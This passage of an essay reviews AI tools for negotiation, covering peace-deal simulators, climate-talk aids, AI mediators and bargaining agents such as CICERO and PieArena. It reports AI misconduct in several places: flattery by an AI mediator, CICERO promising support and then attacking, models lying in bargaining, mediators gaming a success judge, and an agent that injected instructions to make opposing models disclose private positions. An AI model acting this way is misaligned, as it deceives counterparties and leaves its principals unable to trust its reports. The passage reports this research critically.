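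But the limits on Ukraine's forces also show how much the results depend on the list of options. CSIS's *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, the public version, treats the 20 provisions as items that a user either includes or leaves out. That allows about a million combinations, which a computer could easily check, although some make no sense, such as Ukraine both joining NATO and renouncing membership. Restrictions on Ukraine's military are a single item. President Trump's peace plan mentioned a limit of 600,000 troops, which CSIS noted might still leave Ukraine with one of the world's ten largest armies. A near-zero score for "restrictions" is weak evidence of whether Kyiv would accept that limit.

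CSIS also tried replacing the experts with an LLM. For *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025), researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play national leaders and answer each survey question 1,000 times. Like the experts' answers, the model's answers ruled out NATO membership for now and opposed requiring Ukraine to formally recognize Russia's occupation. However, they portrayed Moscow as far less flexible about Ukrainian rearmament than the experts' answers did. They also treated Western companies' access to Ukrainian resources as close to a red line, whereas an LLM judge in the later analysis of Trump's plan rated Western investment in those resources very positively.

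Negotiators could draw opposite conclusions from the two exercises, which may have framed the question differently. Averaging 1,000 answers removes random variation but leaves any bias in place. The choice of model could also affect whether a simulated Kremlin accepts or rejects a draft. In another Futures Lab test, reported by Michigan Public, some models chose force in fewer than 17 percent of crisis scenarios and others in up to 45 percent.

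### A pilot in climate talks

Small delegations to climate negotiations often need help finding out what everyone wants, which is the first step in searching for trade-offs. Germany's development ministry (BMZ) and its partners built NegotiateCOP to help with this. According to BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*, the free tool uses LLMs to search thousands of official submissions, identify demands and red lines, and show where countries' positions overlap.

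Even grouping countries by their positions involves judgment. Two countries may look like allies if software compares their emissions targets, but like opponents if it compares their views on who should pay. The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026) described an app that sorts countries' submissions by "areas of alignment", and warned that its unknown designers could nudge countries into alliances or opposing groups.

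In July 2025, the startup ComplexChaos and the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations, which also helped build NegotiateCOP, tested AI in Bonn with climate negotiators from nine African countries. The AI interviewed participants, raised perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions as they worked. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91 percent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, empathy rose by 35 percent and coordination time fell by 60 percent.

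The people who run ComplexChaos wrote that article and cite feedback collected after the sessions. They don't give the number of participants, mention a comparison group or explain how they measured empathy or time saved. The results are an encouraging sign that negotiators were willing to use the tool. They provide little evidence about bargaining between opponents, because the aim was to help these delegations prepare and find shared priorities before the main talks. The organizers also didn't report whether the participants got better terms afterwards.

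### Where scoring and drafting fail

Some parties cannot give the scores that a package search needs. The CSIS list puts the return of deported Ukrainians, including kidnapped children, alongside gas transit. A government may refuse to say how much gas revenue would make up for leaving a child in Russia, and may find the question offensive. Seul warned at the Belfer Center that AI could oversimplify moral reasoning in conflicts over sacred values. Choosing between two complete packages is easier for a party than assigning points, but it doesn't help if one package requires the party to give up something it will not trade for anything.

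Other parties could give scores but won't, because the scores would show an opponent what they are prepared to give up. CSIS avoids this problem by asking experts for the scores, so its search relies on what outsiders think each government wants.

Issues that cannot be divided cause a different problem. If issue 1 in the Adjusted Winner example is all-or-nothing, A cannot give B 45 percent of it. The most equal of the efficient packages then gives A issue 1 and B the other two. A gets 60 points and B gets 50, which is less for both than when issue 1 could be divided. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero points to each side, Nash's rule would give A issues 1 and 2 and B issue 3, for 90 points to A and 40 to B.

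Sometimes it is better to redefine the issue. Software that listed "control of the Sinai" as one item would have missed the 1979 agreement between Egypt and Israel, which separated sovereignty from the presence of troops. An LLM that reads each side's reasons for its demands might suggest such a separation. This could be its main advantage over older software, which can only search the list it receives.

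A drafting tool can also do harm by making a text clearer. Negotiators often leave a phrase vague on purpose, so that each side can sign and explain it differently at home. After Camp David, Carter gave Begin a letter acknowledging that Israel would read "Palestinians" in the text as "Palestinian Arabs" and "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". An LLM told to remove inconsistencies might have imposed one set of terms and reopened the dispute. Checking for inconsistencies is useful when an adviser compares a draft with its own side's instructions, but a model can't determine from the wording alone whether an inconsistency is deliberate. Ukraine's "nonaligned" status with a later option to join NATO, for example, could be a mistake or a deliberate compromise. Vagueness can also cause disputes, and Carter and Begin soon disagreed about how long Begin had promised to stop building settlements.

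Translation adds room for disagreement. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text allowed it to, and the dispute helped lead to war in 1895. An LLM could list the obligations in each version separately and compare them, which might well catch a "must" in one language and a "may" in the other. It would be less reliable in languages with little training text, so lawyers who read both languages would still have to check the comparison.

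Such a check would also flag UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which in English calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The French text can mean "from the territories", which suggests all of them. The looser English wording helped the resolution pass unanimously, so a tool that made the two versions match without flagging the difference could have lost it votes.

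## AI as mediator between the parties

The CSIS tools look for terms that Ukraine and Russia might accept, but they rely on outsiders' guesses about what each government wants. A mediator can ask the parties themselves. It also has to keep a conversation going between people who may not trust each other or the mediator.

### A mediated negotiation, step by step

In the earlier example, A values X at 70 points and Y at 30, B has the opposite priorities, and walking away is worth 40 to each. Suppose both sides open by demanding both X and Y.

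Mediators often begin by talking privately with each party, a step called intake or pre-mediation. They ask what the party wants, why, and what it will do if the talks fail. If A insists that both issues are vital, the mediator can ask which loss would be harder to explain to A's board. Software can interview A and B at the same time, though it then has to keep each side's answers from the other.

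The mediator estimates each side's priorities from these answers. The estimates don't have to be exact. If the mediator thinks A's priorities are 60–40 instead of 70–30, it will still recommend giving X to A and Y to B. But if it gets both sides' priorities backwards, it will recommend the opposite trade, which is worth 30 points to each side, and both will walk away. It is therefore safer to check an estimate with another question before proposing anything.

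Once the parties are talking, the mediator has to decide at every turn whether to speak. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces an AI mediator that checks for four problems: conflicting views of the facts, anger or distrust, faulty reasoning, and failures to communicate. It rates their urgency and speaks only if the rating passes a set threshold.

An AI mediator's style of mediation affects what it says. A facilitative mediator asks open questions and restates what people say, but offers no solutions. An evaluative mediator gives an opinion on each side's case, predicts what would happen without a settlement, and may suggest terms. A transformative mediator tries to improve how the parties treat each other and leaves the terms to them. The ProMediate system can also use a problem-solving style, which combines questions and opinions to push the parties towards a compromise.

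If B rejects an even split and accuses A of stalling, a facilitative mediator might reframe the accusation as a need for a firm date and ask B which half of the split bothers it more. An evaluative mediator might warn B that an arbitrator would probably award it no more than half. A transformative mediator could ask A to describe B's worry in A's own words, while a problem-solving mediator would propose X for A and Y for B. ProMediate's mediator drafts three possible responses, scores each against the problems it has detected, and uses the best.

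Developers can also base an AI mediator's style on an existing tradition. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its mediator 11 strategies based on Chinese manuals for community mediators. These include citing the law, asking one party to imagine the other's position, and staying vague about who was at fault. The mediator moves from understanding the dispute to intercession and then reconciliation, but can go back a stage if someone needs more reassurance.

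Finally, the mediator needs a rule for when to stop. In *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), simulated talks succeed when every party says it agrees, and fail when one walks away or after 100 turns. Real negotiators should also confirm the terms separately, because people can leave a conversation with different ideas of what they agreed to. The mediator must also be able to declare deadlock. If walking away were worth 75 points to A and 70 to B, no package would satisfy both, and more pressure could at best produce a deal that one side regrets.

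### An AI intake compared with a human one

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI with professional mediators, but only at the intake stage. Their system has four main modules, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- A prediction module reads the conversation and estimates 11 things about the person, including their priorities, their emotional state and how cooperative they are.
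- A dialogue module uses those estimates to hold the conversation. It starts by building rapport, then asks about preferences, possible trade-offs, the other side's view, emotions, confidence and relationships before closing. Its instructions tell it to ask questions and not to offer solutions, so its style is mostly facilitative.
- A critic module checks each message before the person receives it. It rejects messages that repeat an earlier question, for instance, or ask two at once.
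- A summary module writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute among three roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student played one roommate and talked for 8 to 10 minutes with either the AI (20 students) or a human mediator (18 students). The other two roommates were fictional, and the AI had no information about what they wanted. A second study tested a revised AI on 22 more students, without a human comparison group. The table gives average ratings out of 5 before and after the conversation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

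| | First AI | Human mediator | Revised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47* | 3.09 → 3.73* | 3.00 → 3.41 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 → 4.07* | 3.18 → 3.91* | 3.68 → 4.09 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 | 2.91 → 3.82* | 3.68 → 4.41* |

In the first study, trust and confidence in the outcome rose by similar amounts with the AI and with a human. Only the AI made students feel significantly better prepared to stick to their principles and handle frustration, and neither made them feel better prepared to understand their roommates. Bergen and Kraus call the results "broadly comparable", but they tested each group's change separately, not the difference between the groups, and a real difference could easily go unnoticed in samples this small. Some answers also seem to be missing, because twenty whole-number ratings cannot average 3.47.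 All the averages are consistent with 15 respondents in the AI group and 11 in the human group.

The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root mean squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans. This is promising because a mediator that misreads priorities will propose the wrong trades. However, finding a trade also requires knowing the other side's priorities, and the experiment ended before any joint session, so it didn't test whether better estimates lead to better agreements.

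The first AI also flattered people. About 37 percent of its messages contained praise or agreement, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. This matters because intake is partly meant to make people more flexible. Because a mediator talks to all the parties, its flattery could harden every side's position, rather than just one side's as an adviser's does.

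For the second study, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to praise less, challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. The share of affirming messages fell to 17 percent, but the rise in trust was smaller and no longer significant, perhaps because people like being agreed with. The reported results don't include the importance ratings, so it is unclear whether the revised AI made anyone more flexible.

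The ratings may also partly reflect participants' trust in a mediator they assumed was human. The AI was instructed not to mention that it was an AI when introducing itself, but to answer honestly if asked. A minister would know that the mediator was software and might confide less in it.

### Joint talks with simulated parties

Joint sessions are harder to study because each one needs several people and can take hours. Most researchers have LLMs play the parties instead, which allows thousands of trials but does not show whether real people would react the same way.

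ProMediate uses six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including a contract for a new antidepressant and a drought in a river basin shared by four states. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, plays all the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. GPT-4.1 then infers each party's position from what they say and scores how closely each pair agrees, from 0 to 1. Success is measured by how much the average score rises from the first ten turns to the last ten.

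The table shows that rise in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations. The "basic" mediator follows two simple prompts, and the "social" one uses the problem checks and mediation styles described above.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Basic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
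| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the social mediator helped most in the hardest talks, between competing parties. That is true in relative terms, but its advantage over having no mediator was about 3.8 points with both competing and accommodating parties. With parties who avoided conflict, both mediators did worse than having no mediator. Perhaps they raised disagreements the parties had been setting aside, which could lower the score but still be useful if the dispute would have come up later anyway.

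The quality of an intervention, as rated by GPT-4.1, was also a poor guide to its effect. The ratings of how well the LLM mediator handled each problem had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster.

SoCRATES is a larger and more demanding test. Yun and colleagues used AI to find real disputes in eight fields and turn them into 40 fictional cases. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, played the parties. The researchers kept only cases that ended in impasse in all three trial runs without a mediator. They then tested eight models as mediators, with 600 runs each, and varied the number of parties and their history, temperament, culture and approach to conflict. The mediator received the shared background and the conversation, but not the parties' private priorities or what they planned to do if talks failed.

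Each run has a matching run without a mediator. If S is the final agreement score, from 0 to 1, the mediator's gain is

(S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without).

For example, if the parties reach 0.40 alone and 0.55 with help, the mediator has closed 0.15 of a 0.60 gap, or 25 percent. The eight models averaged 25.9 percent. GPT-5.4-mini did best with 34.4 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 33.0 percent. Both are small versions of their developers' models, so larger ones might do better.

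The mediators closed 41 percent of the gap in disputes over transactions, but 22 percent in international disputes and 17 percent in disputes within organizations. These averages rest on only five cases per field, but they are a reason not to assume that a system able to settle an argument over a sale can also help two governments.

Intervening more often did not help. The two models that intervened most, on nearly a third of the parties' turns, closed only 16 and 20 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.4-mini intervened on 23 percent of turns. Early interventions worked best with competing or emotional parties, before positions hardened. Later ones worked better when there were three parties or a long history, probably because a summary is most useful once there is a lot to keep track of.

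SoCRATES and ProMediate report conflicting results for competing parties. In SoCRATES, every mediator scored 19 to 64 points lower when the parties competed than in the basic version of the same cases. Qwen3-235B, which dropped the most, had closed about 56 percent of the gap in the basic version, so it apparently left competing parties further apart than they would have been without a mediator. Case selection may explain part of these drops. The researchers chose disputes whose unmediated runs had failed, and if they reused those runs as the comparison for the basic version, a new run would tend to look better even with a useless mediator.

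SoCRATES's scoring is probably more reliable than ProMediate's. Yun and colleagues compared automatic scores with two trained graduate students' ratings of 1,844 excerpts. The correlation was 0.82 for the SoCRATES method and 0.37 for ProMediate's, which scores every issue at every turn, even when nobody is discussing it. ProMediate's differences of three or four points therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

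ProMediConv reports much higher success, but it uses an easier standard. Wei and colleagues collected 972 real cases, mostly about neighbours, work, families and land, from Chinese books on mediation and had LLMs reconstruct the conversations. In the tests, LLMs play the parties using profiles of their situations and claims. Mediation counts as successful if another LLM judges within 20 turns that the parties have explicitly resolved the dispute.

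The mediator that Wei and colleagues trained on these cases succeeded 90.7 percent of the time. They report no comparison with unmediated talks. A version that picked its strategies at random succeeded in 67.7 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5, an old model with no special training, reached 85.2 percent. Either the simulated parties gave in easily or the judge was lenient.

Some of the successes were also superficial. Wei and colleagues found that mediators sometimes got the parties to agree without dealing with all of their claims. Training encourages this if it rewards the mediator whenever the judge declares a case resolved. To detect it, the researchers also measured how far each party's attitude changed. Their trained mediator had the highest success rate but not the largest change in attitudes. A signed agreement between states reached this way could fail at the first disputed inspection.

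### A facilitator for groups of real people

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), by a second team led by Ziyi Liu, tested AI facilitators on people instead of simulated parties. The team recruited 432 people online and put them in groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, chose a charity and bargained over real money. In the bargaining task, members A and B could share $9, A and C $7, B and C $5, or all three could share $10. Anyone left out got nothing. Everyone knew all the payoffs, so there were no private priorities to discover.

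In this first round, the facilitator followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task. An LLM then studied the transcripts, surveys and results, and wrote a playbook for all three tasks. It revised the playbook repeatedly, using another LLM's judgments of whether each version led to better choices than the last. The final 53 rules favour restraint. The facilitator should stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, put one question to one person, and not suggest numbers that might anchor the group's decision.

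The researchers tried the playbook on 462 new people. Compared with the first round, the facilitator spoke 25 percent less often, and participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 out of 5. But groups were no more likely to reach a deal. About 90 percent agreed on who would share the money in both rounds, while the share that recorded a valid division fell from 84.6 to 76.8 percent. That drop could be due to chance, or it could be because the playbook left out a reminder that shares had to be whole dollars.

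GUIDE doesn't show whether an AI facilitator is better than none, because every group had one. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two rounds at random. They write that in earlier live experiments, AI facilitation rarely increased agreement, although people liked having it. Participants could also feel more included without taking part more equally in the discussion.

### How talks between states differ

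In all of these tests, the people or models negotiating can accept a deal on the spot, whereas diplomats usually cannot because they are bound by instructions from their governments. In 1982 the American and Soviet arms negotiators Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky worked out a compromise on nuclear missiles in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. An AI mediator that interviewed only the two negotiators would have counted this as a success. To find a deal that could last, it would also need to know what the people who write the instructions would accept, and they may not want to talk to it.

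Some of the bargaining also happens outside official channels. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed, and insisted on keeping that secret. A mediator that followed only the official messages would have missed this second concession.

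Kennedy kept the deal secret partly so that allies and voters wouldn't think Washington had traded away Turkey's defences under pressure. Outside audiences make it harder to infer negotiators' priorities from what they say, since a delegate may give an angry speech for the evening news and be ready to compromise an hour later. ProMediate and SoCRATES both measure agreement from the conversation, so in real diplomacy their methods could register a deadlock when a delegate is only performing for the public.

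Mediators between states also often contribute resources of their own, such as money and troops. Jimmy Carter revised drafts, and the United States also supported the treaty between Egypt and Israel with billions of dollars in aid, helped pay for new Israeli air bases to replace those in the Sinai, and later sent troops to join the force that monitored the peninsula. In Bosnia in 1995, American envoys negotiated while NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb forces, and NATO troops then enforced the peace agreement.

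### Leverage, relationships and disputes without a mediator

These cases support the serious objection to AI mediation that human mediators succeed through leverage and relationships that software lacks. The earlier house sale shows why leverage matters. If the buyer's limit is 10,000 below the seller's, a good question might reveal that one of them has misjudged their alternatives. If it doesn't, even a skilled mediator will fail unless someone contributes the missing 10,000. A threat can also create a bargaining range by making it worse to walk away, and a guarantee can help with the commitment problems that Fearon described.

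Relationships can matter even when the mediator has little power. The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay group in Rome, mediated the talks that ended Mozambique's civil war in 1992. It had no army and little money, but it had built contacts with both sides over years of aid work. Governments and the United Nations still had to provide funds and peacekeepers to carry out the agreement.

The same problem appears in much smaller disputes. In one of the ProMediConv examples, the mediator tells a man that the village committee will give him land for his plants and trees. In another, the mediator suggests bringing in a party's close friend to help. An LLM can easily write these sentences, but the offer of land is worth something only if the committee has the land and has agreed to give it.

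AI could be useful without replacing Carter, because many disputes have no mediator and much of the preparation for talks happens without one. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61 percent did so in family cases. Time and cost are common reasons for cutting this stage short. Preparing with an AI that is somewhat worse than a good human mediator could still be much better than not preparing. An AI could also interview every delegation at a climate summit in one afternoon, which no human mediator could do.

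This reply works better for preparation than for disputes that nobody mediates. Two companies may lack a mediator because their dispute is too small to justify the fee, and cheap software would help them. States at war often have several governments offering to mediate. If they still aren't talking, it is more likely because one side expects to win or because neither trusts the other to keep a promise, and a free mediator wouldn't change either of those.

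AI and human mediators can also divide the work. Bergen and Kraus designed their system to prepare people for a session with a human mediator, and they warn that its summaries could misrepresent what a party wants. Letting each party correct its own summary first would be an easy precaution. Software could also estimate where a mediator's money or guarantees would help most, as with the missing 10,000 in the house sale.

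But if software handles the intake, the human mediator misses the first private conversations, where mediators get to know the parties and earn their trust. A mediator who reads a good summary instead may understand the dispute better but have less influence when the talks get difficult.

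## AI agents that bargain for a party

An AI agent that bargains for a party needs more trust from that party than one that only gives advice. A person can discard a bad suggestion, but the other side may accept an agent's bad offer before anyone at the company or ministry has read it. Researchers have been building bargaining programs for more than twenty years, at first mostly to play games.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

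Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each move, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Players often need a neighbour's help to advance, but no promise is binding. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes the early programs, which followed hand-written rules and could only move pieces. In 2002 a group of programmers released a formal language that let programs negotiate with each other, and from 2019 neural networks made the programs competitive with people.

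CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first AI agent to reach human-level play in the game Diplomacy while negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combined planning with language. A planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks CICERO's best move. It also picks a move for the player CICERO is talking to, choosing the one that would help CICERO most among those the player might plausibly make. A language model then writes a message that fits both moves. For example, if CICERO plans to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, the message might ask Austria for that support. Filters then remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would be strategically unwise.

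Experts rated the messages in 126 game situations. Giving the language model the board and the plan raised the share of messages that fitted the plan from 76 to 93 percent.

Earlier agents that trained against copies of themselves did badly in games with several people, because they had learned habits that human allies didn't share. Meta therefore penalized CICERO in training for straying too far from how people play. A company that trains its negotiating agent only against other software runs the same risk when the agent deals with a human supplier.

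CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than once. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and concluded that CICERO won through strategy but was still poor at persuasion and deception. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that it negotiated well.

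CICERO, an AI agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, based its messages on the move it was planning when it sent them, which kept them fairly honest. But it recalculated its plan after every message and played the latest version, so it could promise support it planned to give and then attack. Unlike Diplomacy players, a supplier would not expect such reversals.

General-purpose LLMs can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, although the game software rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. One small model won nine games out of ten, instead of three, when it was told to play much more aggressively.

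### From instructions to a recorded deal

A company's delegate has to learn its goals from its principal, whereas a player in a game gets them from the rules. The principal usually provides scores for the possible terms, a reservation value and a list of terms the delegate must never accept. LLM delegates receive all this as written instructions. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty in price bargaining, each model gets its role, the item, its own reservation price, some information about its opponent's reservation price, a persona and the rules. It replies with its reasoning, a message to the opponent, a choice to offer, accept or reject, and a price if it makes an offer.

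The delegate then estimates what the other side will accept. One program from de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, fits a straight line to the other side's past offers. If a seller has asked for 105, 100 and 95, it will probably ask for 90 next. From this the program works out how likely the seller is to accept any given price, and chooses the offer x with the highest expected value:

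P(x) × (value of x) + (1 − P(x)) × (value of continuing),

where P(x) is the chance that the other side accepts x.

Suppose a buyer's AI agent may pay up to 100. It estimates that the seller would accept 80 with probability 0.3 and 90 with probability 0.8, and it expects to gain 5 from further talks if the seller refuses. Offering 80 has an expected gain of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5, and offering 90 has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so the agent offers 80. In the last round, a refusal leaves the buyer with no gain, so the expected gains fall to 6 and 8, and the agent offers 90. Such an agent concedes as the deadline approaches, so a seller who knows the deadline can wait for the higher offer.

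A delegate should sometimes consult its principal before continuing. The seller may insist on 103, which is beyond the delegate's authority, or ask for an exclusive contract, which the principal never scored. An LLM can easily invent a plausible preference about exclusivity, so it is safer to send the principal two complete packages and ask which is better. Each question takes time, though, and a delegate that asks about everything is acting as an adviser. Limited authority can also strengthen a delegate's position, as domestic opposition can strengthen a national leader's, because "my board would never approve that" is easier to believe when it is true. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) includes such limits in its test, in which 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, bargain for a user under privacy and consent constraints.

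Once the parties agree, each delegate should record the terms separately in a fixed format, and ordinary software should compare the two records before anyone relies on the deal. The principal should also keep the instructions it gave its delegate and the full exchange of offers, in case of a later dispute over what the delegate was allowed to do.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

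Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then paired each agent with every other. The agents bargained over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came mainly from the instructions. The first version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, and according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the journal version covers more than 180,000.

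Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). The table shows how each trait related to results in the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue for another.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No significant difference |
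| Own points, all negotiations | More | No significant difference |
| Own points, when they reached a deal | Fewer | More |
| Joint value, when they reached a deal | No significant difference | Less |

Warm agents came out ahead because they reached more deals, not because they got better ones. Whether a warm agent is the better choice depends on what the party can get elsewhere. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 80 percent of its negotiations, at 50 points each, and a dominant one in 60 percent, at 60 points each. If the party gets nothing when talks fail, the warm agent averages 40 points and the dominant one 36. If it can get 30 points elsewhere, the averages are 46 and 48. The other side's alternatives matter too. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a party with very poor alternatives may keep talking even to a cold opponent.

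Warm agents may have earned fewer points per deal because they conceded too much, or because they closed low-scoring deals with stubborn opponents that colder agents would have lost. People also wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may have written better ones in other respects.

The overall winner told its agent to work through its goals, price limits and the other side's likely priorities in writing before making an offer. Human negotiators get the same advice, but an agent can follow it every time. The winning agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for value claimed.

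The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by manipulation. Its messages tried to get opposing models to follow its instructions and disclose private information about their bargaining positions. Most people would notice this, but developers train LLMs to follow instructions, and many of the agents complied. They also rated the negotiation badly, which put this agent in the bottom 4 percent for the impression it left and lowered its overall ranking. Its author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations, so some commercial developers know about the tactic. The overall winner's instructions included safeguards against this kind of disclosure.

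### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and compared them with trained people, using exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. In each exercise, two sides with private priorities have up to six rounds to agree. Some exercises concern only price, while others, such as a job offer, have several issues the sides can trade against each other.

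GPT-5 negotiated a property sale against students who had nearly finished a negotiation course. Over 68 sessions, it took 60.3 percent of the available gain and the students took 39.7 percent. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with randomly assigned roles, students who had received extra coaching on this type of problem took 53.8 percent over 40 sessions. That difference was not statistically significant, but 40 sessions are too few to show that the two were equally good. The students were negotiating for course credit, feedback and a lottery, and had less to lose than someone selling a building.

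In another job exercise, the researchers paired negotiators of the same kind and measured how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87.4 percent. The table shows some of the results for pairs of models, with and without scaffolding (extra software around a model). One part of this scaffolding tracked what the other side seemed to want, and another planned each round.

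| Model | Alone | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Scaffolding helped the weaker negotiators most and barely changed GPT-5's result. But in exercises with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80 percent of the time without scaffolding and 57 percent with it, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of.

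Models with similar results could lie at very different rates. LLM judges put the rate at about 11 percent for Grok 4, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to claim slightly more. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, and one model's rate rose from 6 to 47 percent. Claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check, and in a single exercise a lie has no later consequences. GPT-5.2 received one of the best scores for reputation despite its lie rate, so a delegate that seems courteous when its principal skims the transcript may still have lied.

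A delegate can also get a good deal while miscalculating its value. Grok 3 negotiated about as well as the students, but only 15 percent of its calculations were correct. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 5 percent, while GPT-5.2 made no errors. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record only 68 percent of the time. Its records were often invalid because it had added an explanation to otherwise correct terms.

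Most models almost never accepted a deal worse than walking away, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 2.5 percent of the time and ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese model, did so 5 percent of the time. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had excluded models that could not reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed, so an unscreened model could easily do worse. At a rate of 2.5 percent, a company with 2,000 supplier contracts would have 50 bad deals. A simple program that checks every acceptance against the reservation value would block them, provided the terms have been scored correctly.

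The newest models in PieArena date from late 2025, and it compares only GPT-5 with students. *Used Car Salesbots?* has since tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply-chain contracts, more capable models captured more of the available gain and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off. Scores for 2025 models may therefore understate what current models can do.

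### Language models against specialized programs

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built nine programs that bargain for a party without using an LLM, and ran them all in a simulated freight market where shippers pay carriers to move goods. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, over price alone. A matching procedure then chose which of the agreed deals went ahead, so a carrier that had agreed on a good price could still lose the customer to a cheaper rival.

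The table shows how six of the programs performed as carriers. Profit is the average amount above the route's reference price, and the last two columns give the share of negotiations in which the carrier ended up with a customer.

| How the program chooses offers | Profit, balanced market | Customer won, balanced market | Customer won, few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with shrinking concessions | −$46 | 93% | 94% |
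| Search over possible offers | $71 | 69% | 23% |
| Optimization of expected value | $84 | 80% | 69% |
| Imitation of the optimizer | $99 | 79% | 62% |
| Trial and error, without rivals | $90 | 62% | 16% |
| Trial and error, with rivals | $29 | 92% | 92% |

The three most profitable programs did not differ significantly in the balanced market. When shippers were scarce, the program that had learned without rivals won a customer in only 16 percent of negotiations. In its training, no shipper had ever agreed to its price and then chosen another carrier. The version trained with rivals kept its customers but conceded too much. When it played a shipper, the researchers saw it open at about 94 percent of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted immediately. They traced this to a mismatch between its training and its use in the tournament. No program was best in every setting, and the optimizer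 and its imitator ranked seventh and eighth of nine as shippers in the balanced market.

The researchers then tested nine open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, against three fixed rivals: the rule-based program, the optimizer and its imitator. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the optimizer and imitator by a significant margin, and won none. Against the rule-based program, they lost ten, won four and had four inconclusive results. Two of the four wins came from models that often failed to complete a deal. They came out ahead because a forfeit scored zero, while the rule-based carrier lost money on average. Llama 3.3 70B did best. As a shipper, it earned $1,264 on average, more than any rival, but the difference could be due to chance.

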